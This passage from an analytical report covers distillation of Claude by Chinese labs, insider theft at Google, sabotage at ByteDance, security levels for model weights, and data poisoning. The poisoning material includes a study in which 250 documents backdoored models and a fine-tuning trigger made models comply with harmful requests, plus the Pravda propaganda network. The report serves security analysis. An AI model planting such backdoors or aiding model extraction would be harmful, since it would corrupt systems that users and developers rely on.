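
Finding out who is behind the accounts is harder. The laboratories reach Claude through resellers known as "transfer stations", which open accounts under false identities and pay with fake or stolen cards. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' traffic with that of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one group of accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba moved to another, and some of those accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Evidence that an account was used for distillation is therefore only weak evidence that a particular laboratory was behind it.

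For the February cases, Anthropic says it compared internet addresses, infrastructure and request metadata, and in some cases received confirmation from other companies. The metadata led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. The timing of MiniMax's traffic matched its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

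Anthropic has high confidence in these attributions, but outsiders cannot verify them, as with GTG-1002. The links to named staff would be strong evidence if Anthropic published them, because a reseller's ordinary customers would have no reason to resemble Moonshot's senior employees.

Account records also can't show how the answers were used. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent claimed in July that the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. Such marks would connect the copying to the finished product, so they would be more useful to outsiders than another count of exchanges.

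### What the accused answered

The companies have said little. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), an Associated Press article, reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the American advisory. Moonshot declined to comment to AFP, according to CNA's *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'*. In July, Moonshot had told a Chinese newspaper that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, not from distillation. A better architecture and copied training data can both improve the same model, so the architectural changes don't rule out distillation.

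In a statement of 9 September, carried in Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, China's Commerce Ministry called the US accusation groundless and distillation a neutral technique. The ministry accused Washington of double standards, saying American companies had themselves reported extensively distilling Chinese models. It also said some American companies were abusing their market power by imposing overly broad geographic restrictions on users.

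The comparison with American distillers is weaker than it looks, because many Chinese developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. An American company can usually distil those models without false names or stolen cards. The complaint about geographic limits is more interesting, because it challenges the rules that the Chinese companies supposedly broke. But objecting to those rules doesn't entitle a company to pay with someone else's card.

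*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" that helps other countries catch up. Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

### Theft or breach of terms

Distillation itself is not illegal, as Reuters notes. Using a model's outputs against its owner's terms breaks a contract, but it is less clear whether it also infringes intellectual property. American officials have worded that claim fairly carefully. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that some collection of outputs "could" amount to intellectual-property theft. The Chinese side said it was open to acting in such cases but made no concrete commitments.

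Fedasiuk thinks the United States should punish the fraud but not restrict distillation itself. He argues that a ban would be unenforceable, because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data, and that it would protect two or three leading laboratories at the expense of every other American developer. This seems right, since the theft of cards and access keys has victims however a court might rule on the answers.

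It is unclear whether the copying counts as espionage. Claude's ordinary answers are hardly private, because Anthropic sells them to customers in many countries. Extracting Claude's full reasoning is closer to espionage, because Anthropic withholds it. One laboratory allegedly ran more than 12,000 test requests to find ways to extract it.

Critics add that American developers also trained on other people's work without asking. Universal Music Publishing Group, Concord and ABKCO are suing Anthropic over song lyrics in two cases, one of which covers more than 20,000 songs and seeks over $3 billion. BMG has filed a third case. Anthropic says its use of the lyrics was fair use, a defence in American copyright law. The critics have a point, since both sides have defended taking material that its owners wanted to control. But a loss in court would not excuse the theft of access keys from Anthropic's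 users.

### State policy or commercial habit

The American advisory says the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". Awareness is a much weaker charge than direction, and the agencies call even awareness only "likely".

Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation but do not instruct companies to distil American models. In January 2026 eight agencies published a plan for AI in manufacturing that supports the technique as a way to make models cheaper and easier to run, which an American company might also recommend. One person told Reuters that Chinese developers had recently asked the industry ministry where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins, which makes it less likely that they were acting on orders.

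Commercial motives can explain most of the copying. Chinese developers have limited computing power and strong competitors at home, and Claude's answers cost far less than the research behind them. The government may well know and approve, since the results help its wider AI programme, but the public evidence fits a government that tolerates the copying at least as well as one that planned it.

### How much of China's progress it explains

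The American agencies call distillation the "core" of the six companies' AI development. An American official told Reuters it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and said engineering, algorithms, data and model design mattered too.

The agencies also criticize DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million, which helped cut the chipmaker Nvidia's market value by about $600 billion in one day. They say the figure leaves out the true cost of the data that DeepSeek got by distillation. That objection is fair, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek's engineering was unimportant. Fedasiuk credits R1's efficiency mainly to a change in how DeepSeek used reinforcement learning.

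Anthropic has an interest in this argument. It has long supported American controls on chip exports. It says distillation makes those controls look less effective than they are, because people mistake copied abilities for Chinese innovation. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours tough measures, conceded in spring 2026 that the public record didn't show how much any particular laboratory depended on distillation.

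Better evidence came in November, after American companies had strengthened their defences. Claude now summarises its reasoning instead of showing it in full, and Anthropic can require users it finds suspicious to prove their identity. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, another Reuters report, says these safeguards had slowed Z.AI and Moonshot. They were part of the reason Z.AI missed its November target for GLM-5.5. Moonshot had started distilling Google's and Meta's models instead.

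This suggests that distillation had been helping, since losing it hurt. The evidence comes from anonymous sources, though, and Z.AI still released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with a new design. Distillation probably helped Chinese developers follow the leaders more closely than they otherwise would have, without accounting for everything they built. As the Shanghai researchers warned, relying on it too much could also leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

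### Washington's response

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 22 April 2026. The bill would give the executive branch 180 days to identify the companies behind large extraction campaigns and the resellers that supply them with accounts. Officials would publish a list and decide whether to put those companies on the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology. The president could also freeze their property but would not have to. Just Security defends this discretion because a threat that the president can withdraw gives the accused a reason to stop.

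In a memo to federal agencies on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused mostly Chinese actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). He promised to share intelligence with companies and to explore ways of holding foreign actors accountable. The Next Web notes that the memo was a policy statement with no binding force. The next day the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing.

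In June a presidential memorandum ordered the military and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster and included protections against Chinese distillation, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. Bessent threatened sanctions in July. The September advisory told companies what to look for and suggested that they subtly alter the answers their models give suspected copiers.

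American companies have also been unsure how much they may tell each other, because antitrust law limits cooperation between competitors. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI share some information about distillation through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Just Security has urged the government to confirm that narrow exchanges about attackers are legal, as it did for cybersecurity in 2014. That reform would be easy and clearly useful, since a laboratory blocked by one company can try another.

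Sanctions would be more disruptive, because American cloud companies would have to screen their customers and firms that had built products on Chinese models would face hard legal questions. This may help explain why Washington has threatened more than it has done. As of mid-October, it had put no Chinese model developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). A month later, Hansen (2026) was still urging the government to pass the bill and pursue such listings in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

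Anthropic's published accounts describe bans and blocked requests but no lawsuit against a Chinese developer. Alibaba went to court in June to challenge the Pentagon's decision to list it as a Chinese military company. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft* gives the dates of the court challenge and the listing. The listing came two days before Anthropic's letter.

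The strongest measure to affect the accused companies in 2026 was a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November. It requires licences for overseas data centres that rent advanced computing power to Chinese companies, above a level of roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Guidance of 1 December gave some existing operators until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission. Moonshot, which prefers to rent abroad, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to overseas computing power entirely.

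## Insiders at Google and ByteDance

Distillation can copy some of what a model does, but doesn't teach a rival how to build the computing systems that trained the model. Employees know how those systems work, and some could also spoil a training run. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, took thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and data centres. At ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, an intern allegedly sabotaged his colleagues' research.

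### What Ding took

Ding was born in China, moved to the United States in 2010 and joined Google in 2019. He worked on software that helps graphics processors (GPUs), the chips most companies use to train AI, run efficiently in Google's data centres. According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded confidential material to a personal account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023.

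Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* puts the total at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages. According to The Wire China, a business magazine that reported on the trial, prosecutors alleged that only 2,425 of those pages contained trade secrets, and they counted 105 secrets in all.

The secrets covered Google's own AI chip (the TPU), its GPU systems, a network card that moves data between machines, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer. The largest models don't fit on a single chip, and dividing the work well among many can cut training from years to weeks. The charges didn't concern model weights. Anyone who used the files would still have needed many chips, but might have avoided years of trial and error in connecting them.

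### Ding's two start-ups

By early 2022 a Chinese recruiter had introduced Ding to six companies, and none had hired him. In May he had a video call with Yuan Ye, the chairman of a Beijing start-up called Rongshu, and later that month he made his first upload. In June Rongshu offered him a job as chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month. He spent nearly five months in China from late October and met investors on Rongshu's behalf while he still worked at Google.

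Ding's lawyers said that he had copied the notes to remember his own work, and that the notes were unrelated to his businesses. The Wire China reports that prosecutors offered no evidence that he forwarded the files or opened them after uploading them. But his messages complicate the defence. In August 2022 Yuan asked him to tell Rongshu's software team about Google's internal library. Ding preferred to wait until he was back in China, and wrote that the documents were confidential but that knowledge was not, once a person had left the job.

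Ding left Rongshu in April 2023 and started his own company, Zhisuan, to sell software for managing large groups of AI chips. He applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that trains and funds start-ups. Prosecutors said he gave a Google vice-president as a reference, answered the programme's email himself from an account in the man's name, and downloaded a voice changer the day before a scheduled call. MiraclePlus accepted him. In November he pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. He also circulated a company document with the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", referring to Google's system.

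### How Google found out

Google logged its employees' file transfers and checked whether they logged in from the place where they had scanned their badges. While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned his badge for him at the office in California.

On 2 December 2023 Ding uploaded another 66 files, and this time Google noticed. An investigator questioned him by video six days later. Ding said he had no other job and had saved the files as evidence of his work. He signed a statement saying he had deleted everything, and the investigator closed the case without discovering the earlier uploads.

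On 29 December, somebody tipped Google off about the presentation in Beijing. Investigators searched Ding's full activity history and found the other uploads, 19 months after the first one. Ding had already resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January. The FBI searched his home on 6 January.

Google had therefore recorded the theft as it happened, but nobody had checked the right records. Ding was also unusually careless, since he advertised his knowledge of Google's technology from a stage. Someone who took the same files and kept quiet would probably have had a good chance of getting away with it.

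### The verdict and the Chinese state

Prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft in March 2024. In February 2025 they raised this to seven counts of theft and added seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secrets. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that the jury deliberated for three hours on 29 January before finding him guilty of all 14. In the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official called this the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage and said Ding had stolen "on behalf of China's government".

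Less than seven months after the verdict, on 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts and left the theft convictions in place. Miller (2026), in *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*, quotes him calling the case "the rare criminal trial" in which prosecutors won a conviction without enough evidence on one element of the crime.

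To convict Ding of espionage, prosecutors had to prove only that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government or a body it controls. Chhabria had ruled earlier that a foreign government need not have sponsored or coordinated the theft, Courthouse News reported. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains the acquittal by saying prosecutors never proved that Ding was working for China, but the law does not require that proof.

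Ding finished copying the trade secrets in spring 2023, but the evidence that he wanted to work with the state came from that autumn. The state-owned Lingang Group had discussed investing 10 million yuan in Zhisuan. Ding's presentation named Lingang and a Chinese industry ministry's think tank as prospective customers. He had also prepared an application to a government talent programme, saying his product would help China reach the international level in computing power. Chhabria would not infer from this evidence what Ding had intended when he copied the secrets months earlier.

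Prosecutors pointed out that Ding had copied the files again in December 2023, from his online account to his own computer. By then he clearly hoped to do business with the state. But the judge said they had not argued at trial that this second copying was a theft. Ding's lawyer said a few sentences to the jury could have solved the problem. So the acquittal depended partly on how prosecutors had presented the case.

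The trial produced very little evidence that the Chinese state was involved. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria as finding no indication that Ding's Chinese colleagues were affiliated with the government, or that he meant to give it the secrets. By late 2023, the judge said, Ding had merely formed a plan "to make money off the Chinese government". China's policies gave him reason to think Google's methods would be worth money there. A government that offers such rewards can benefit from thefts it never ordered and may not know about.

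On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. Prosecutors had asked for 70 months, according to Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*, a Vietnamese news report, while the defence had asked for three months of home confinement. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes the judge as calling the theft a "systematic, brazen effort". Ding must also pay Google about $190,000 in restitution. Mint gives his fine as $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives it as $2,500.

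Ding is appealing his conviction, and the Justice Department is appealing the acquittal. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three firms linked to MiraclePlus, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). China's commerce ministry said the country's AI achievements had "nothing to do with" stealing trade secrets.

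The sanctions probably matter much more to MiraclePlus than to Zhisuan, which Ding's lawyers describe as defunct. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan. According to the indictment, Ding signed an agreement giving a MiraclePlus affiliate 7 percent of the company in exchange for capital. Both statements could be true if the money never arrived.

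### The intern at ByteDance

In October 2024 rumours spread on Chinese social media that an intern had wrecked a huge training run at ByteDance. An anonymous open letter on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, accused him of interfering with colleagues' experiments for two months and wasting the work of nearly 30 people. It said he had altered shared training software and colleagues' saved models, and had made jobs stop at random. It also said he attended the meetings where his colleagues tried to find the fault, which would have told him what they suspected.

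ByteDance confirmed that an intern on its commercial technology team had maliciously interfered with the training of a research project, and said it had dismissed him in August. It denied that he had affected its commercial products or large language models, and said that claims of damage to 8,000 GPUs and losses of tens of millions of dollars were seriously exaggerated.

The open letter is much more detailed than the company's statement, but its author was anonymous and obviously angry. ByteDance had access to the records but also a reason to play down the damage. The safest conclusion is that somebody sabotaged a research project, but the scale remains uncertain. Chinese media reported that the intern was unhappy about how his team shared out computing power. He reportedly denied responsibility and blamed other interns.

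In November ByteDance sued him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and a public apology. The sum is far below the rumoured losses, which fits the company's account, but there would be little point in suing an intern for tens of millions of dollars. A few weeks later NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gave a best-paper award to research he had led while working with ByteDance. He was evidently talented, and his colleagues had little reason to suspect him.

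No foreign rival seems to have been involved, but a state's agent in the same job could do similar damage, and would have more reason to keep it small enough to escape notice.

### Why quiet damage is hard to catch

Large training runs often break down without sabotage. Meta reported in 2024 that a run for its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Most came from faulty hardware. An engineer whose job crashes will therefore suspect a bad chip or a bug long before suspecting a colleague.

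Damage that doesn't crash anything is harder still to find. Two runs of the same experiment give slightly different results, because training involves random choices such as the order in which the model sees its data. Suppose a new method improves a model's test score by one point, and the scores of otherwise identical runs typically vary by about a point. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 16 runs with the method and 16 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. If a saboteur halved the improvement, the researchers would need about 63 of each.

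Laboratories can afford this many runs for small experiments but not for large ones, which may cost millions of dollars each, so they often try something only once or twice and go by the result. If a good method fails because somebody has tampered with it, the team may drop it and never learn that it worked. A saboteur might achieve more this way than by destroying a finished model, since the team would notice the loss and could train the model again.

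Developers can limit who may change shared software, record every change and use a separate system to rerun experiments that fail unexpectedly. Rerunning an experiment only helps if the second system has not been sabotaged too, and software that falsifies calculations could affect both. These precautions also slow down honest researchers, so a laboratory in a hurry will be tempted to skip them.

### How well developers protect model weights

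Model weights are easier to guard than ideas or experiments, because they are stored in a file that few people need to copy. RAND's 2024 study of how to protect weights defines five security levels, based on which attackers a developer at each level should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources RAND assumes they have |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
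| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND judged that no developer could reach Level 5 at the time, and that doing so would require new research and help from national security agencies. A state that regards AI as decisive for its military power might well treat a leading model as a top priority, so Level 5 is the relevant standard for the contest between the United States and China.

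Developers have claimed much less. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said that the new measures should stop most criminals and corporate spies. It made no such claim about sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically. That falls somewhat short of Level 3, which covers insiders. In August 2025 xAI said that its protections were sufficient against a motivated non-state attacker. In its framework that year, Google DeepMind recommended Level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research, but this doesn't show what the company has in place. Outsiders can't check any of these claims, and developers have good reasons not to publish the details of their defences.

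The size of the file helps defenders somewhat. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Sending it out at 100 megabits a second takes 80,000 seconds, about 22 hours. At 1 megabit a second it takes 8 million seconds, about 93 days, which gives somebody a reasonable chance of noticing. A developer can therefore slow a theft by limiting the traffic leaving the machines that hold the weights, and Anthropic included an early version of such limits in its 2025 measures.

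The limit has to cover all those machines together, because a thousand servers sending 1 megabit a second each could move the terabyte in a little over two hours. A thief could also compress the file or carry it out on a drive. Traffic limits also don't prevent distillation.

They wouldn't have stopped Ding. If his 14,000 pages averaged 100 kilobytes each, the total would be 1.4 gigabytes, which he could have transferred in about three hours even at 1 megabit a second.

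No government or developer has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights, though weights have leaked in other ways. In 2023 somebody posted those of Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. The lack of confirmed state thefts is only mildly reassuring, because a victim may not disclose one. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messages the year before and read discussions of its technology. OpenAI told its staff but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual.

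### Lawsuits and travel advice

American AI companies also accuse each other of taking secrets. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, claiming he had copied confidential material about its Grok model before accepting a job at OpenAI. The next month it sued OpenAI, which denied the accusations. A judge dismissed that complaint in February 2026 because xAI had alleged too little about what OpenAI, as opposed to the departing employees, had done, but allowed xAI to amend it. Scale AI, which supplies training data, has sued its competitor Mercor over customer documents that a former employee allegedly took.

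An engineer who copies files before changing jobs looks much the same to a security team whether the new employer is in San Francisco or Shanghai. This is a reason to be careful about attributing every Chinese case to the state. It is also a reason for laboratories to watch for unusual copying by anyone, since focusing on nationality would miss many thieves.

The Chinese government also worries about losing secrets. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that the travellers might reveal confidential information about China's progress, or that the US government might detain them and use them as bargaining chips. The advice was not a formal ban, but people who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and brief officials afterwards. According to The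 Information, DeepSeek held some employees' passports, which would also make it harder for a foreign competitor to recruit them.

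## Corrupted data, code and chips

A saboteur can interfere with an AI developer's models without working there. Developers train on text from the public web, which anyone can add to, and they depend on chips and software from other companies. A rival could corrupt any of these before a model reaches its users. Researchers have made some of these attacks work in experiments, but there is much less evidence that states have carried them out.

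### Backdoors from 250 documents

A backdoor is a hidden fault that shows only when a model encounters a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase in a user's request, so ordinary testing can miss it. Researchers had already planted backdoors by poisoning training data, but they assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 percent. In a large training set, that share is a huge amount of text, so the biggest models looked the hardest to poison.

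Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). Most of the team worked at Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They generally used more training data for larger models, and trained the largest on 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set to try to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

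A hundred poisoned documents weren't enough to create the backdoor, but 250 were enough in models of every size, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training data. At the 0.1 percent that earlier work had assumed, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

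If the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant as training sets grow, poisoning gets easier, because the developer has more text to check and the attacker has more places to hide the poison. One person could write 250 documents. The attacker would also have to get them into a training set, but that is probably possible. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of the text in Wikipedia, which developers commonly train on.

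The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model on examples of good answers. Here the backdoor made two existing models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Whether it worked depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data, and in the Llama tests this held even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. Developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom a rival might be able to infiltrate.

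### What the experiment leaves open

This experiment did not show that 250 documents would backdoor a leading model. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion weights, about 50 times as many as the largest model the team trained. Developers also give their models a lot of further training to make them helpful and safe. The team did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive this, and describes earlier findings as inconclusive. In a separate test, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The team says it did not demonstrate a successful attack from start to finish.

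The effect was also harmless. Anthropic describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviour as low-stakes in its summary. A saboteur would probably want something more useful than gibberish, such as a model that writes code with a security flaw only for a particular customer. Souly and colleagues don't know whether more complicated behaviour needs more documents.

Some news reports have overstated the result. *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, a Czech article on Centrum.cz, says that 250 documents are enough to get information into a model of any size. But the team trained its models to react to a trigger phrase, which is easier than training them to state a falsehood as fact. The phrase hardly occurs anywhere else, so nothing in the clean data contradicts the poisoned documents. A false claim about a famous event has to compete with thousands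 of accurate accounts. If a few hundred documents can change what a model states as fact, they will most likely do so on obscure subjects, such as a little-known village, where the clean data may contain nothing to contradict them.

Poisoned data on the public web is also hard to aim at one country's models. If a Chinese agency poisoned English-language websites, it might damage Alibaba's models as well as OpenAI's. The agency could tell Alibaba which pages to leave out, but every company it warned would make the secret harder to keep.

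Companies that copy a rival's model by distillation are much easier to target, because the rival's model generates their training data. American agencies have advised developers to alter the answers they give suspected copiers. Doing so would be data poisoning in self-defence, since the altered answers could go straight into the copier's fine-tuning data. However, ordinary customers who use the same resellers as the copiers might get worse answers too.

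### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to corrupt other countries' AI comes from Russia's Pravda network, a group of websites that republish, in dozens of languages, material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and officials. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, exposed the network in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) put its size at about 150 sites. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024.

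Few people seem to read them. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the network appeared to be aimed at chatbots, a tactic it called "LLM grooming". Centrum.cz reports that Katharina Bews, a data journalist at the German broadcaster NDR, reached a similar conclusion from the network's German edition. That edition, which contained translation errors, had published more than 800,000 articles in three years and took 80 percent of its material from channels on the messaging service Telegram.

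In a much-quoted remark, John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". This shows that some Russian propagandists have thought of influencing AI, but Dougan wasn't describing the Pravda network's plans. The network's founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko, reportedly began his career in web development and search engine optimisation, so he may have been targeting Google's search results before he thought of chatbots. Publishing millions of articles is also a cheap way to appear productive to the network's funders.

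The articles could reach a chatbot's users in two ways. A developer might collect them as training data, which would change the model itself. Or the chatbot might find them while searching the web for an answer, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and lets the developer reduce the problem by changing what the search returns. Only the training route resembles the attack that Souly and colleagues studied, but most tests of chatbots don't separate the two.

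### NewsGuard and its critics

In March 2025 NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims 33 percent of the time. *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda* (Shumlianskyi, 2025) lists the ten chatbots NewsGuard tested and says the test used 15 false claims. Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* says the chatbots debunked the claims 48 percent of the time.

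A month later another team found a rate of only 5 percent. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an article in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They asked from Manchester and Bern, repeating each question several times, and got 416 answers, of which 21 supported a false claim. The chatbots cited a Pravda site in 34 answers, but only four of those used the site to support a false claim.

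The choice of questions probably explains some of the gap. Alyukov and colleagues took five of their questions from NewsGuard. Three more concerned claims that reputable outlets had widely debunked, which makes them easy to answer for a chatbot that can search the web. The last five concerned details that appeared only in Pravda's stories. Almost all of the 34 citations came in answers to NewsGuard's questions or to the last five.

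The average also depends on which chatbots are tested, and a high average over ten chatbots can include some that do quite well. Gemini supported false claims in 13.5 percent of its answers, well above the average for the four. In a May 2025 test by NewsGuard, Claude gave false information in response to only 3 of 45 prompts, or about 7 percent.

Alyukov and colleagues complain that NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of prompts or its scoring rules, used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and confused repeating a claim with flagging it as false. The first complaint is the most serious because nobody can repeat the test without the prompts. The last is less convincing because NewsGuard counted debunked claims separately, although outsiders can't check how it scored individual answers.

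Alyukov and colleagues instead attribute the citations to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches for such a subject finds mostly unreliable sources and uses them. Pravda republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western outlets cover the same subject, yet the chatbots cited it almost only on niche subjects. If the network had successfully groomed the models, they argue, its sites should have turned up in answers to all kinds of questions.

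This persuasively explains why the chatbots cited Pravda, but it explains less about what the network is trying to do. The team concedes that a campaign could deliberately exploit data voids, but argues that it would concentrate on niche claims. That seems too strict, because automatic copying takes so little effort that the network has no need to concentrate. At 3.6 million articles a year, it will fill many voids without anyone having to find them. Lawfare discusses data voids and deliberate seeding as two parts of the same problem, which seems more accurate.

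Voids can also close. UTS (2025), an Australian university, published a small retest of two of NewsGuard's prompts, one about Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Donald Trump and the other about Volodymyr Zelensky banning Trump's social network. ChatGPT and Copilot called both stories false and linked to fact-checks. The test's author calls it anecdotal, but the result is what one would expect once fact-checkers had written about the claims.

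### The tests of 2026

The British think tank Demos tested chatbots on claims from another source of Russian propaganda, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which the late mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin set up in 2021. The European Union and the United States have sanctioned it. Lasi.lv's *Pētījums*, a Latvian news report, says that Demos questioned models from five companies about 50 of the foundation's narratives, in English, French and German. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) puts the total at 3,000 answers. About one in six supported or amplified the foundation's claims, 31 percent discussed them without mentioning their source, and 52 percent rejected them. OpenAI replied that the model Demos had tested was no longer in use and had been available only to developers, not in ChatGPT.

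The highest rates come from the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026). The study deliberately used questions about data voids, such as whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, a claim that appeared only on sites aligned with the Russian state. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims in 70 percent of its answers, and Mistral Large in 71 percent.

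| Test | What it asked about | Answers that repeated or supported the claim |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims from the Pravda network, ten chatbots | 33 percent |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 questions, some about widely debunked claims, four chatbots | 5 percent |
| Demos, July 2026 | 50 narratives from Prigozhin's foundation, models from five companies | 16.6 percent |
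| Global Disinformation Index, October 2026 | Contested or false claims with little or no mainstream coverage, two models | 70 and 71 percent |

The tests measured different things, so these numbers don't show that chatbots are getting worse. The Global Disinformation Index counted an answer as repeating a claim even if it also warned the reader. Claude, for example, attributed the Volnoye claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation, which seems a good answer. Counting only answers that presented the claim as true lowers the rates to about 20 percent for Claude and 34 percent for Mistral. The questions were also deliberately difficult, so even these lower rates don't measure how often ordinary users meet Russian propaganda.

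Mistral was also inconsistent. When the researchers asked it about Volnoye eight times, it sometimes answered that there was no evidence for the claim and sometimes stated it as fact. Asking each question only once could therefore give a misleading result.

Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. NDR's journalists found that chatbots cited the Pravda network in only two of 30 queries, but NewsGuard found that Claude handled Russian claims worse than it had in May 2025. In one case Claude said a fabricated report in the French magazine *Le Point* was real.

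Developers can try to block the sites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers removed the Pravda network from its training data, along with other domains that the European Union had sanctioned. NewsGuard doubts that blocklists are enough, because the network keeps adding addresses and the same stories appear elsewhere.

A small test by the Global Disinformation Index supports this doubt. When the researchers kept 191 sites out of Claude's searches, the number of answers that drew on them fell from 30 of 34 to one, but the answers agreed with the Russian claim about as often as before. The organisation compiles such lists for advertisers, so it had no obvious reason to play down their value. It would probably help more if chatbots told users when a claim comes only from one side of a war, as Claude did about Volnoye.

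### Insecure code from DeepSeek

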